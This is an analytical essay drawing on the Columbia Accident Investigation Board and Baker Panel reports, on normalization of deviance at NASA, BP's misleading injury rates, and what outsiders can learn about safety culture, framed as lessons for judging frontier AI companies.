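# What the Columbia and BP Texas City inquiries imply for judging safety at AI companies

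## Safety culture and the two inquiries

On 1 February 2003, NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Each disaster led to an outside inquiry that examined the organisation as well as its equipment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that NASA had come to accept a known danger. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James A. Baker III, concluded that BP had misread falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

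Both inquiries now come up in arguments about frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they raise the question of whether outsiders can tell that an organisation is unsafe before a disaster shows it. This is difficult because the evidence that is easiest to collect can be misleading, and in these cases it suggested that both organisations were safe. Columbia had completed 27 missions before its last one, and BP's workers were getting hurt less often.

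### What "safety culture" means

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice, regardless of its written rules. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a report on the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. Other writers on nuclear safety used it without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In a later report (IAEA, 2002), the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that the concept had been vital to discussions of safety in many industries for a decade.

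Safety culture has no settled definition. *What is safety culture?*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several competing definitions, including "the way we do things around here". The Columbia Board described organisational culture in similar terms, as "the assumptions that employees make as they carry out their work".

The vagueness matters to anyone judging a company from outside. The IAEA group expected every organisation that read its description of a good safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for tangible signs of the intangible attitudes, such as an internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management. The group also warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. An outsider can easily find such a unit on an organisation chart but can't easily tell how much influence it has.

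The Baker Panel held that how an organisation balances production against safety partly defines its safety culture. It quoted the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that "no organization is just in the business of being safe". The balance can differ between sites, or between work groups on one site, so someone who visits a company's best plant may learn little about its worst.

### Normalization of deviance

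The best-known account of how an organisation's sense of danger can weaken comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger. Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA knew that the seals had come back eroded from earlier flights but kept flying the shuttle.

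Vaughan began by looking for misconduct. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia University's *Columbia Magazine*, quotes her as saying that the presidential commission's report on the accident left her with a picture of "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives. For instance, the commission had taken NASA's "waivers" to mean that requirements were recklessly waived, but a waiver was a formal procedure with its own rules. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reprints a passage in which Vaughan recalls finding that the supposed violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake. The book popularized her term for the process behind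 that mistake, normalization of deviance, which is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Nobody could check the condition of the shuttle's O-ring seals during a flight, so engineers examined them afterwards, worked out what had happened and tried to fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. The process went roughly as follows: officials acknowledged the problem, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. At the next review, people compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time, and no longer with the original standard. Each step was small and documented, and the shuttle kept returning safely.

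Vaughan argues in *System Effects*, a later essay, that trained engineers did not see where this was heading because the warnings were much less clear at the time than they look now. Seal damage on one flight might be followed by little or none on the next, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some damage fell outside the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them again. Damage that turned up often enough became routine, and people took the pattern as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies on many parts of the shuttle, so one more did not stand out.

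The night before the launch is the hardest part to reconcile with an account that has no villain. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F (2°C). Vaughan argues that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe. One can accept that and still think the managers judged badly. A cautious organisation would have required proof that the flight was safe, but by then the engineers, in effect, had to prove that it was dangerous.

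Vaughan also considers money and deadlines. NASA needed to keep to its schedule partly to secure its annual funding from Congress, and she describes a "culture of production" that favoured going ahead. But she points out that NASA stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. Schedule pressure was harmful in ambiguous cases, where a thorough analysis would have taken time and the vehicle seemed to be working despite the problem.

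Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy is the part of her argument that bears most directly on outside judges. She means that the overseers had no independent view of how serious the O-ring problem was, even though everyone at NASA knew about it. NASA put every launch through a four-level review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial, but the senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information and so ratified the engineers' conclusions. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only occasionally, and a problem that the engineers had not classed as serious did not reach it.

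Vaughan's concept explains accidents better than it predicts them. She started from an explosion and worked backwards to the anomaly that caused it. Someone inspecting NASA in 1985 would have found a long list of accepted anomalies, most of which never destroyed a shuttle, and nothing to show that the O-rings would be the fatal one. The inspector could still have asked whether NASA was judging new damage by the original standard or by comparison with the last flight.

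### Two kinds of safety and how to measure them

The Texas City inquiry centered on the distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common injuries such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from a hazardous industrial process. A corroded pipe that leaks flammable liquid is a process safety failure even if nobody is nearby.

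The same injury can be a matter of personal safety or process safety, depending on its cause. In an example from the Baker Panel, a mechanic falls to their death from a raised platform in a refinery. The death is a personal safety matter if the mechanic simply slipped, but a process safety matter if a sudden release of steam caused the fall.

The remedies also differ. Machine guards, protective equipment and training prevent many ordinary injuries, and the worker at risk usually has some control over the hazard. Preventing an explosion takes many layers of protection, including sound design, working alarms, inspections, correct procedures and people who understand why each layer is there. The person standing next to the equipment doesn't control most of these. A company that is good at preventing ordinary injuries can therefore still be bad at preventing explosions.

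Safety managers also distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm after it has happened, from leading indicators, which track the condition of safeguards before harm happens. For a driver, the number of past crashes is a lagging indicator and brake pad wear is a leading one. In a refinery, the share of equipment overdue for inspection is a leading indicator, though an imperfect one, because equipment can fail the day after it passes inspection.

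The usual US measure of personal safety, the recordable injury rate, is a lagging indicator. It is the number of work injuries above a set severity per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

If a plant's 400 employees work 800,000 hours in a year and suffer four such injuries, its rate is 1.0. This rate is easy to compare between sites and years. When the Baker Panel reported, the US had no equally accepted lagging indicator for process safety. The Panel also doubted that past process accidents could reliably predict future ones, because they are rare and often have unrelated causes.

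A hypothetical example shows how serious the rarity problem is. Suppose a refinery has a one-in-fifty chance of a major explosion each year. It has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, while a refinery ten times safer has a 98 per cent chance. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from a quiet decade about which of the two they are looking at. The Baker Panel described the effect on people, who "can forget to be afraid."

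### The terms of the two inquiries

How far readers can rely on the two reports depends partly on who chose the investigators, who paid them and what they could demand to see.

| | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | Baker Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | NASA, under a plan it had adopted after Challenger | The US Chemical Safety Board, which urged BP to create it |
| Who chose the members | Six held seats by virtue of their government posts; NASA's head named the chair and one NASA official; the Board added five | BP's chief executive |
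| Who paid | NASA, through a separate budget, with some salaries from other parts of government | BP |
| Chair and size | Harold W. Gehman Jr., a retired admiral; 13 members | James A. Baker III; 11 members |
| Mandate | The cause of the accident and the safety of the whole shuttle programme | Safety oversight, safety culture and safety management at BP's five US refineries |
| Powers | Control of the debris search and a free choice of methods under a charter from NASA; interviews confidential and not under oath | No subpoena power; voluntary interviews, not under oath |
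| Duration and report | Nearly seven months; August 2003 | About 15 months; January 2007 |

Both bodies began with ties to the organisation they were to examine. NASA activated the Columbia Board about an hour and a half after losing contact with the shuttle, and the members soon decided that their charter did not make them independent enough. They asked for their own staff, budget and records, the right for the chair to appoint more members, and freedom to publish dissenting views. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, signed a new charter along those lines on 18 February 2003. A week later Gehman asked him to remove the senior shuttle managers who had worked on Columbia's last flight from their roles supporting the investigation, and O'Keefe reassigned several people.

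The Columbia Board still depended partly on NASA. About 400 NASA engineers assisted its staff of more than 120, so the Board formed a separate team to decide which NASA analyses needed independent checking. It also promised witnesses confidentiality, because people who fear for their jobs do not volunteer what they know. As a result, the public could not read those statements.

The Baker Panel began with a recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies. The agency was already investigating Texas City when the refinery had two more serious incidents, on 28 July and 10 August 2005. On 17 August it urged BP to commission an independent panel, and BP agreed the same day. BP's chief executive then appointed the members and judged whether any of them had a conflict of interest. BP could comment on the report and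 ask for factual corrections, but the Panel controlled the text, and only a majority of the Panel could remove a member. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt* records that Merritt, the agency's chair, thanked BP for the funding and called the work thorough, independent and credible, though she was not a neutral judge because her agency had proposed the Panel.

The Baker Panel had no legal power to compel evidence, so it depended on BP's cooperation. That cooperation was considerable, and the Panel did not doubt BP's good faith. The Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. BP withheld legally privileged papers, a small number of others it called sensitive, and certain emails. Company lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers, but not on those with hourly workers. At Texas City, BP asked the Panel to rely on an audit by a firm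 that BP had hired under a settlement with the federal workplace safety regulator. The Panel agreed, on condition that its own consultants could observe the audit and add to it.

The Panel's charter also required it to leave the root causes of the explosion to the Chemical Safety Board and to blame nobody. It is therefore a mistake to cite the Baker report as the official finding on what caused the Texas City explosion.

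The two inquiries were connected, so their agreement about culture is not wholly independent evidence. The Chemical Safety Board listed the Columbia report as reference material for the design of BP's review. Two of the Panel's members, the engineer Nancy Leveson and the psychologist Douglas Wiegmann, had been consultants on the Columbia accident. Vaughan had worked on the Columbia Board's staff as a researcher and writer, so the Board's agreement with her is not an independent test of her theory.

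The Panel's narrower mandate is the more useful one for judging an organisation before a disaster. Four of the five refineries it reviewed were not the site of the explosion, so its reviewers had to look for danger in plants that had not just had such a disaster. They did so knowing what had happened at Texas City, and they had no comparable evidence from other companies. The Panel said that it could not rank BP's process safety as better or worse than that of other companies.

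## The Columbia inquiry: how NASA came to accept foam strikes

About 82 seconds into Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the shuttle's left wing. It made a hole in a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the heat-resistant material that protected that edge. Columbia then spent 16 days in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established that, on the way home, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure until the wing failed and the shuttle broke up.

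*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the organisational part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, starts from the view that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The Board thought that if its inquiry left out the culture, NASA would fix the foam, replace a few managers and believe the problem solved. NASA had known about falling foam since the first shuttle flight in 1981, so the Board had to explain why the agency kept flying.

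### From safety problem to maintenance matter

The external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at −297°F and −423°F (−183°C and −253°C). Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off at launch. The foam prevented this, but pieces of foam came off, some as small as popcorn and others as big as a briefcase. NASA's original design rules forbade this shedding, because a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield. After Columbia's first flight, workers had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect.

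Foam loss turned out to be normal, and pictures show it on 65 of the 79 missions photographed. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the tank joined the shuttle. The ramp lost foam on at least seven of the 72 missions with clear enough pictures to tell, or about one in ten. NASA found two of those seven only after the Board asked it to look again.

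Under NASA's formal process, once officials declared such a surprise an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Over two decades, NASA gradually lowered the standard for closing these anomalies.

| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss from the bipod ramp, a piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, with no record of a fix to the foam |
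| January 1992 | Foam from elsewhere on the tank probably caused most of 159 hits on the heat shield | Launched the next shuttle before closing the anomaly, for the first time |
| June 1992 | A ramp piece of about 26 by 10 inches came off; the shuttle returned with the largest area of tile damage yet | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another called foam loss "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
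| 1993 | Two flights lost foam | Closed the anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| November 1997 | The shuttle took 308 hits | Tried fixes over nine flights, then judged the shedding "acceptable" |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam hit a booster rocket | Declared no anomaly |

By 1990 officials were also calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how long repairs took between flights. The fixes in the 1997 case only brought shedding back to its earlier level, and NASA treated that level as the target even though the written rule still allowed no shedding. Vaughan had called this pattern normalization of deviance, and the Board used her term.

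Managers also seem to have confused two official labels. An "accepted risk" was a danger that NASA understood, could not fully remove and did not expect to recur, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that a problem posed no threat to the crew. Strictly, foam loss did not qualify even as an accepted risk, because it kept recurring and NASA did not understand it. Tests during the investigation indicated that mechanisms NASA had considered a prime cause of foam loss were not feasible in launch conditions.

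NASA had also had a near miss. In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, which may have prevented a burn-through. As soon as Mission Control learned of the strike, it had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have anyone look for damage to Columbia after a similar strike.

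### The October 2002 strike and the station deadline

On 7 October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of ramp foam came off during the launch of Atlantis and dented the insulation on one of its boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended that managers declare an anomaly. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, instead assigned an "action", a lesser category, to find the cause. The deadline was 5 December, after the next scheduled launch, and was later postponed until after Columbia's flight.

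The tank project's manager argued for continuing to fly at a review on 31 October. According to the manager's slides, foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, experienced workers had applied it, and the chance of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The slides also included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. The Board observed that it would be just as accurate to say the chance was as high as before.

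NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the area would not shed foam on a given flight. It reached that figure by counting only the 61 most recent flights, which left out three known losses, and by including the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The Board's own figure implies a chance of about 90 per cent. Over the ten flights NASA then planned in under 16 months, the chance of at least one ramp loss was about 10 per cent by the office's estimate and about 65 per cent by the Board's figure. Most losses would not have destroyed a shuttle, but the office's estimate made another loss seem remote.

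The ten flights were part of NASA's commitment to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and if NASA missed the date, it risked losing support from the White House and Congress for the station's further growth. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. To make up time, managers planned work over holidays, hired a third shift and cut back some tests. By December 2002 they had used up all the slack in the schedule and still expected to be one to two months late.

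Senior NASA officials told the Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date. Many employees disagreed, and the Board found that the weight of the evidence supported them. On the foam decision, however, it concluded only that the deadline may have influenced managers. That caution seems right, because nobody recorded the schedule as a reason for not classifying the foam loss as an anomaly. But the managers in the room knew that delaying the November flight, which was also due to bring a station crew home, would threaten the Node 2 date.

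### Sixteen days in orbit

Photo analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch. It was the largest they had seen, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, and one of the best-placed cameras was out of focus because of poor maintenance. That afternoon, before any detailed analysis, programme managers indicated that they saw no safety issue and no need for engineers to work through the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked anyway, as part of what became the Debris Assessment Team.

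They used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam would have penetrated the tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments, so the equation is only as reliable as those tests, which used debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated Columbia's foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size, and the team believed at the time that it might be 640 times that size.

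Even so, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. Both points were true of small debris, but nobody had shown that they held for a piece this big. A similar model for the carbon wing panels, based on tests with ice, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because it is lighter than ice. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult Boeing's more experienced group in California.

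The team wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and the Board counted three requests for them. The head of the photo group made the first on 17 January, and a contractor's manager made the second by telephone on 21 January. Later that day Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the debris team, emailed the third to a manager in his own department, asking whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

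One manager who had received a request for images telephoned the Defense Department on 21 January to ask what getting them would involve. On 22 January another manager asked the department to start planning for them, and it did. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. Nobody officially did. She never asked the debris team, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes from that day, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the images might be. The Board later described a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew, so it did not accept that looking would have been pointless.

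The debris team heard that managers would seek images only for a "mandatory" need, but its members could not say what "mandatory" meant. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they needed to assess it. The Board called this "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe". Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding managers of NASA's posters, which told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

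On the night of 23 January a flight director told Columbia's crew by email that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except in case a reporter asked. The next day so many engineers came to hear the results of the team's analysis of the strike that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later another manager gave Ham's team a spoken summary, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether this meant they would only have to replace tiles after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes left the subject out.

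Some engineers, as well as managers, misjudged the danger. The debris team concluded that its limited analysis showed no threat to the flight, and on 27 January Rocha and several colleagues agreed. Ham had called the October reasoning "lousy" in an email, and when she asked whether foam was too light ever to do dangerous damage, a colleague answered "NO". But she was interested in the October reasoning mainly because it affected whether the next shuttle could launch on time. The managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle, yet they did not pursue the one check that might have settled whether this piece had fatally damaged Columbia.

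### The silent safety organisation

In its first briefings, NASA told the Board that it was averse to risk and that any employee could halt an operation at a hint of trouble. The Board concluded that the shuttle programme did not work this way. Members of the debris team told investigators that they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their concerns. Managers said after the accident that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. The Board answered that leaders had an equal or greater duty to give engineers a workable way to do so.

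Safety representatives attended meetings at every level during the flight, but they accepted the analysis of the foam strike without challenging it. The log at the safety desk mentioned the strike only twice. When a headquarters manager raised the question of images with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, O'Connor left the matter to the shuttle managers. He had been more active in October, when his questions led the review to relabel foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk", but neither the tank nor the launch plans changed.

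The word "silent" came from the presidential commission on Challenger, which used it in 1986 to describe NASA's safety system. The commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each space flight centre continued to report to the centre's director. An outsider checking whether NASA had followed the advice could have mistaken the office's existence for compliance.

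The Board saw other parallels with Challenger: the ambitious schedule, the demand for proof that a flight was unsafe rather than safe, and the habit of treating each safe return as evidence that damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, had objected to this reasoning about the O-rings: "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred." The Board acknowledged that NASA had run the shuttle differently in the two periods. It is more troubling, for anyone judging an organisation, that the old habits returned although NASA had reorganised, appointed new centre directors and flown 87 missions since returning to flight.

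### An independent technical authority

The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, because it did not trust NASA to reform itself through better attitudes alone. The authority would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Under that arrangement, Dittemore's board could not have downgraded the October foam strike.

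The Board's main models were two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion, kept technical authority separate from the pressure to put ships to sea, and its leaders expected staff to bring them bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to criticise it themselves. SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, began after the Thresher sank in 1963. It set strict requirements for keeping water out of a submarine and granted few exceptions. The Board also drew on the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks whether military rockets are ready for launch.

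NASA already knew some of this. Its safety office had been exchanging information with the Navy's submarine safety staff and had produced an interim report on 20 December 2002, less than four weeks before Columbia's launch. The comparison is limited, though, because the Navy runs many similar vessels and can learn from long experience with each design, whereas NASA had four shuttles that it never fully understood. A separate authority can stop managers from waiving a rule for convenience, but it still has to recognise which anomalies are dangerous.

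### What changed afterwards

NASA set up a new engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run independent tests and analyses. It then put its chief engineer in charge of a technical authority, and later passed much of that authority to engineers at its field centres who did not report to programme managers. In 2005 an outside body, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations the Board wanted carried out before another launch. It found that NASA had fallen short on the three most closely tied to the accident: stopping debris from the tank, toughening the shuttle against impacts, and being able to repair the heat shield in orbit. The Board had required only a detailed plan for the technical authority before flights resumed, so the group's judgment was little evidence of how the authority would work under pressure. Seven members of the group also sharply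 criticised NASA's leadership in a separate statement.

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, and a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off its tank but missed the shuttle. The foam came from a different ramp, which NASA had considered removing but kept. This time cameras caught the loss, the crew inspected the wings in orbit, and NASA suspended further flights. Before the next launch, in July 2006, the chief engineer and O'Connor both recommended waiting for a fix to another source of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two had at least put their dissent on the record, which Rocha had not felt able to do. The flight succeeded, and the shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

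The next test of NASA's habits was Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 for a planned stay of about one to two weeks. Faults in its propulsion system left it unable to manoeuvre for a time as it approached the station. NASA brought the capsule back without its crew, and the astronauts came home in another company's capsule in March 2025. An independent team, whose findings NASA published in February 2026, blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns". The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said that NASA had let engineering decisions be influenced by its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts.

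Some details resemble those of 2003. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). In remarks reported by The Space Review, he said witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Roberto (2026), who had earlier written about how organisations play down ambiguous threats, highlighted a passage in which the investigators said that a "posture of risk acceptance" among NASA and Boeing leaders had divided the joint team.

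NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) pointed out that this put it alongside the two shuttle disasters. But the category also covers costly failures in which nobody is hurt. NASA did some things better than in 2003. It tested thrusters on the ground while the capsule was in orbit, and when doubts remained it did not put the crew back on board.

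NASA also tried to judge culture in advance. After an uncrewed Starliner test went wrong in 2019, it planned to interview Boeing's staff about their workplace before letting astronauts fly. But NASA was not impartial, because it wanted the capsule to succeed, and the later investigation faulted both NASA's own programme and Boeing. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

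## The Baker Panel: how BP's injury rates hid the risk of explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the causes of the explosion that followed, reported in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007) that operators left a tower's drain valve shut for more than three hours while flammable liquid flowed in. The liquid should have been about six and a half feet deep. A faulty gauge showed it below nine feet and falling when it had reached 158 feet. It overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the air, and about 7,600 gallons came out of the top in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and, by the CSB's count, injured 180. All those killed were in or near work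 trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum.

In its full report, the CSB found that in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range that the gauge could measure. The drum had also released flammable material eight times before, and three of those releases were not in any BP database. NASA similarly accepted foam strikes, but its engineers formally reviewed each departure from the standard. At Texas City, operators did not report the high levels, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

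### How the Panel looked for danger

The Baker Panel interviewed more than 700 people, visited each of BP's five US refineries and held a public meeting near each one. In May 2006 it ran an anonymous survey of the refinery workforce, with 65 statements about process safety. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 per cent) answered.

Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of the four refineries other than Texas City. They sampled equipment and records to see whether staff followed BP's safety procedures or whether the procedures were just "paper systems". At the Whiting refinery in Indiana they found a hazard serious enough to report at once. A tower there had relief valves to let out excess pressure. Each valve sat above a rupture disk, a thin barrier meant to burst when the pressure gets too high. Pressure had built up between the disks and the valves, which could have stopped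 the relief system from working. Operators had recorded abnormal readings for seven of the eight disks every quarter for two years.

BP fixed the fault quickly, but its own investigation concluded mainly that staff had failed to recognise the hazard and to follow the repair procedure. The Panel's consultants traced these failures to poor training and weak checks on changes to equipment. Whiting had not had a disaster like Texas City's, so this is good evidence that outsiders can find a serious danger in advance if a company lets them see its equipment and logbooks.

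Survey answers differed widely between refineries, and between operators and their managers. The table gives the percentage of each group that answered unfavourably.

| View expressed | Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's priority on process safety is "empty slogans" more than action | Operators | 17 | 12 | 29 | 54 | 16 |
| | Operations managers | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
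| Operational pressures lead to cutting corners on process safety | Operators | 19 | 11 | 35 | 49 | 28 |
| | Operations managers | 15 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 7 |

The managers' answers alone would have made the five refineries look fairly similar, but the operators' answers at Toledo and Texas City were very different from those at the other three. Toledo looked worse than Texas City on both questions, although the survey came 14 months after the explosion, when BP was already spending heavily to improve Texas City. No other company's workers had taken the survey, so the Panel had no outside benchmark.

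### Why BP trusted its injury rates

BP's executives followed the company's injury rates closely. The rates were better than the industry average and steadily improving. In July 2004, Texas City's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. In March, a pipe rupture had started a fire that caused $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers.

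Leaks were increasing at the same time. Texas City recorded 399 unplanned escapes of material from its equipment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 per cent in two years. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase, because reports of near misses at the site also rose, from 701 to 1,801. But BP had these figures and did not treat them as a warning.

The Panel's central finding was that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave its executives false confidence. Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chair, likewise said in EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* that injury rates reflect the safety of individuals on the shop floor but don't show whether risk is building up inside a plant.

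BP had sensible reasons to count injuries. Driving caused 70 per cent of the deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003, so a campaign for safer driving was reasonable. Federal rules required companies to record injuries, and other oil companies also compared themselves by injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, used the same rates to choose which sites to inspect, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* in Oil & Gas Journal. OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

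BP's pay incentives reinforced the mistake. Until 2006, the performance contracts of BP's corporate refining managers measured safety only by the rates of recordable injuries and severe vehicle accidents. Refinery workers' bonuses also depended partly on injury rates, which gave them a reason not to report injuries. Some refineries paid a bonus for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, which could reward haste in dangerous work. BP raised the bonuses at Texas City for 2004 even though three people had died there that year.

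A change to the bonus formula suggests that these incentives mattered. In 2003, Texas City stopped counting completed process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an audit, towards bonuses. The share of tasks completed fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the change.

BP's audits did not correct the misleading impression its injury rates gave. The auditors, who were mostly BP staff and had no formal training in auditing, focused on whether the required safety systems existed and did too little to check whether they worked. They did find overdue inspections at one or more refineries every year from 2000 to 2005, including at Texas City in 2001 and 2004.

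The board of directors saw even less. BP combined its refineries' figures as it reported them up the company, so senior managers could not tell which refineries were doing badly. In 2003, safety staff told a board committee that they would track leaks and overdue inspections, but their next annual report included neither. The CSB found that the regular safety reports to BP's executives and board also left out Texas City's three major accidents of 2004.

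BP knew before the Texas City explosion that injury rates could mislead. After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the company acknowledged to the British safety regulator that injury measures could "provide a false sense of security", but it kept using the same measures at Texas City. The Panel found the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City striking.

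### What a clean record is worth

A refinery can reduce injuries without reducing its risk of a major explosion. Suppose a refinery's staff work 4 million hours a year, and it cuts recordable injuries from 20 to 10. Its recordable injury rate falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and its workers are safer from ordinary injuries. But the refinery may have done nothing about its pipes and alarms, so its chance of a major explosion may still be 1 in 50 a year.

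As in the earlier example, such a refinery has about an 82 per cent chance of a decade without an explosion, against 98 per cent for one that is ten times safer. A clean decade therefore favours the safer refinery by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.98 divided by 0.82). Someone who first thought a refinery was equally likely to be either kind should end the decade about 55 per cent confident that it was the safer one. The record would have to stay clean for about 127 years to favour the safer refinery by 10 to 1.

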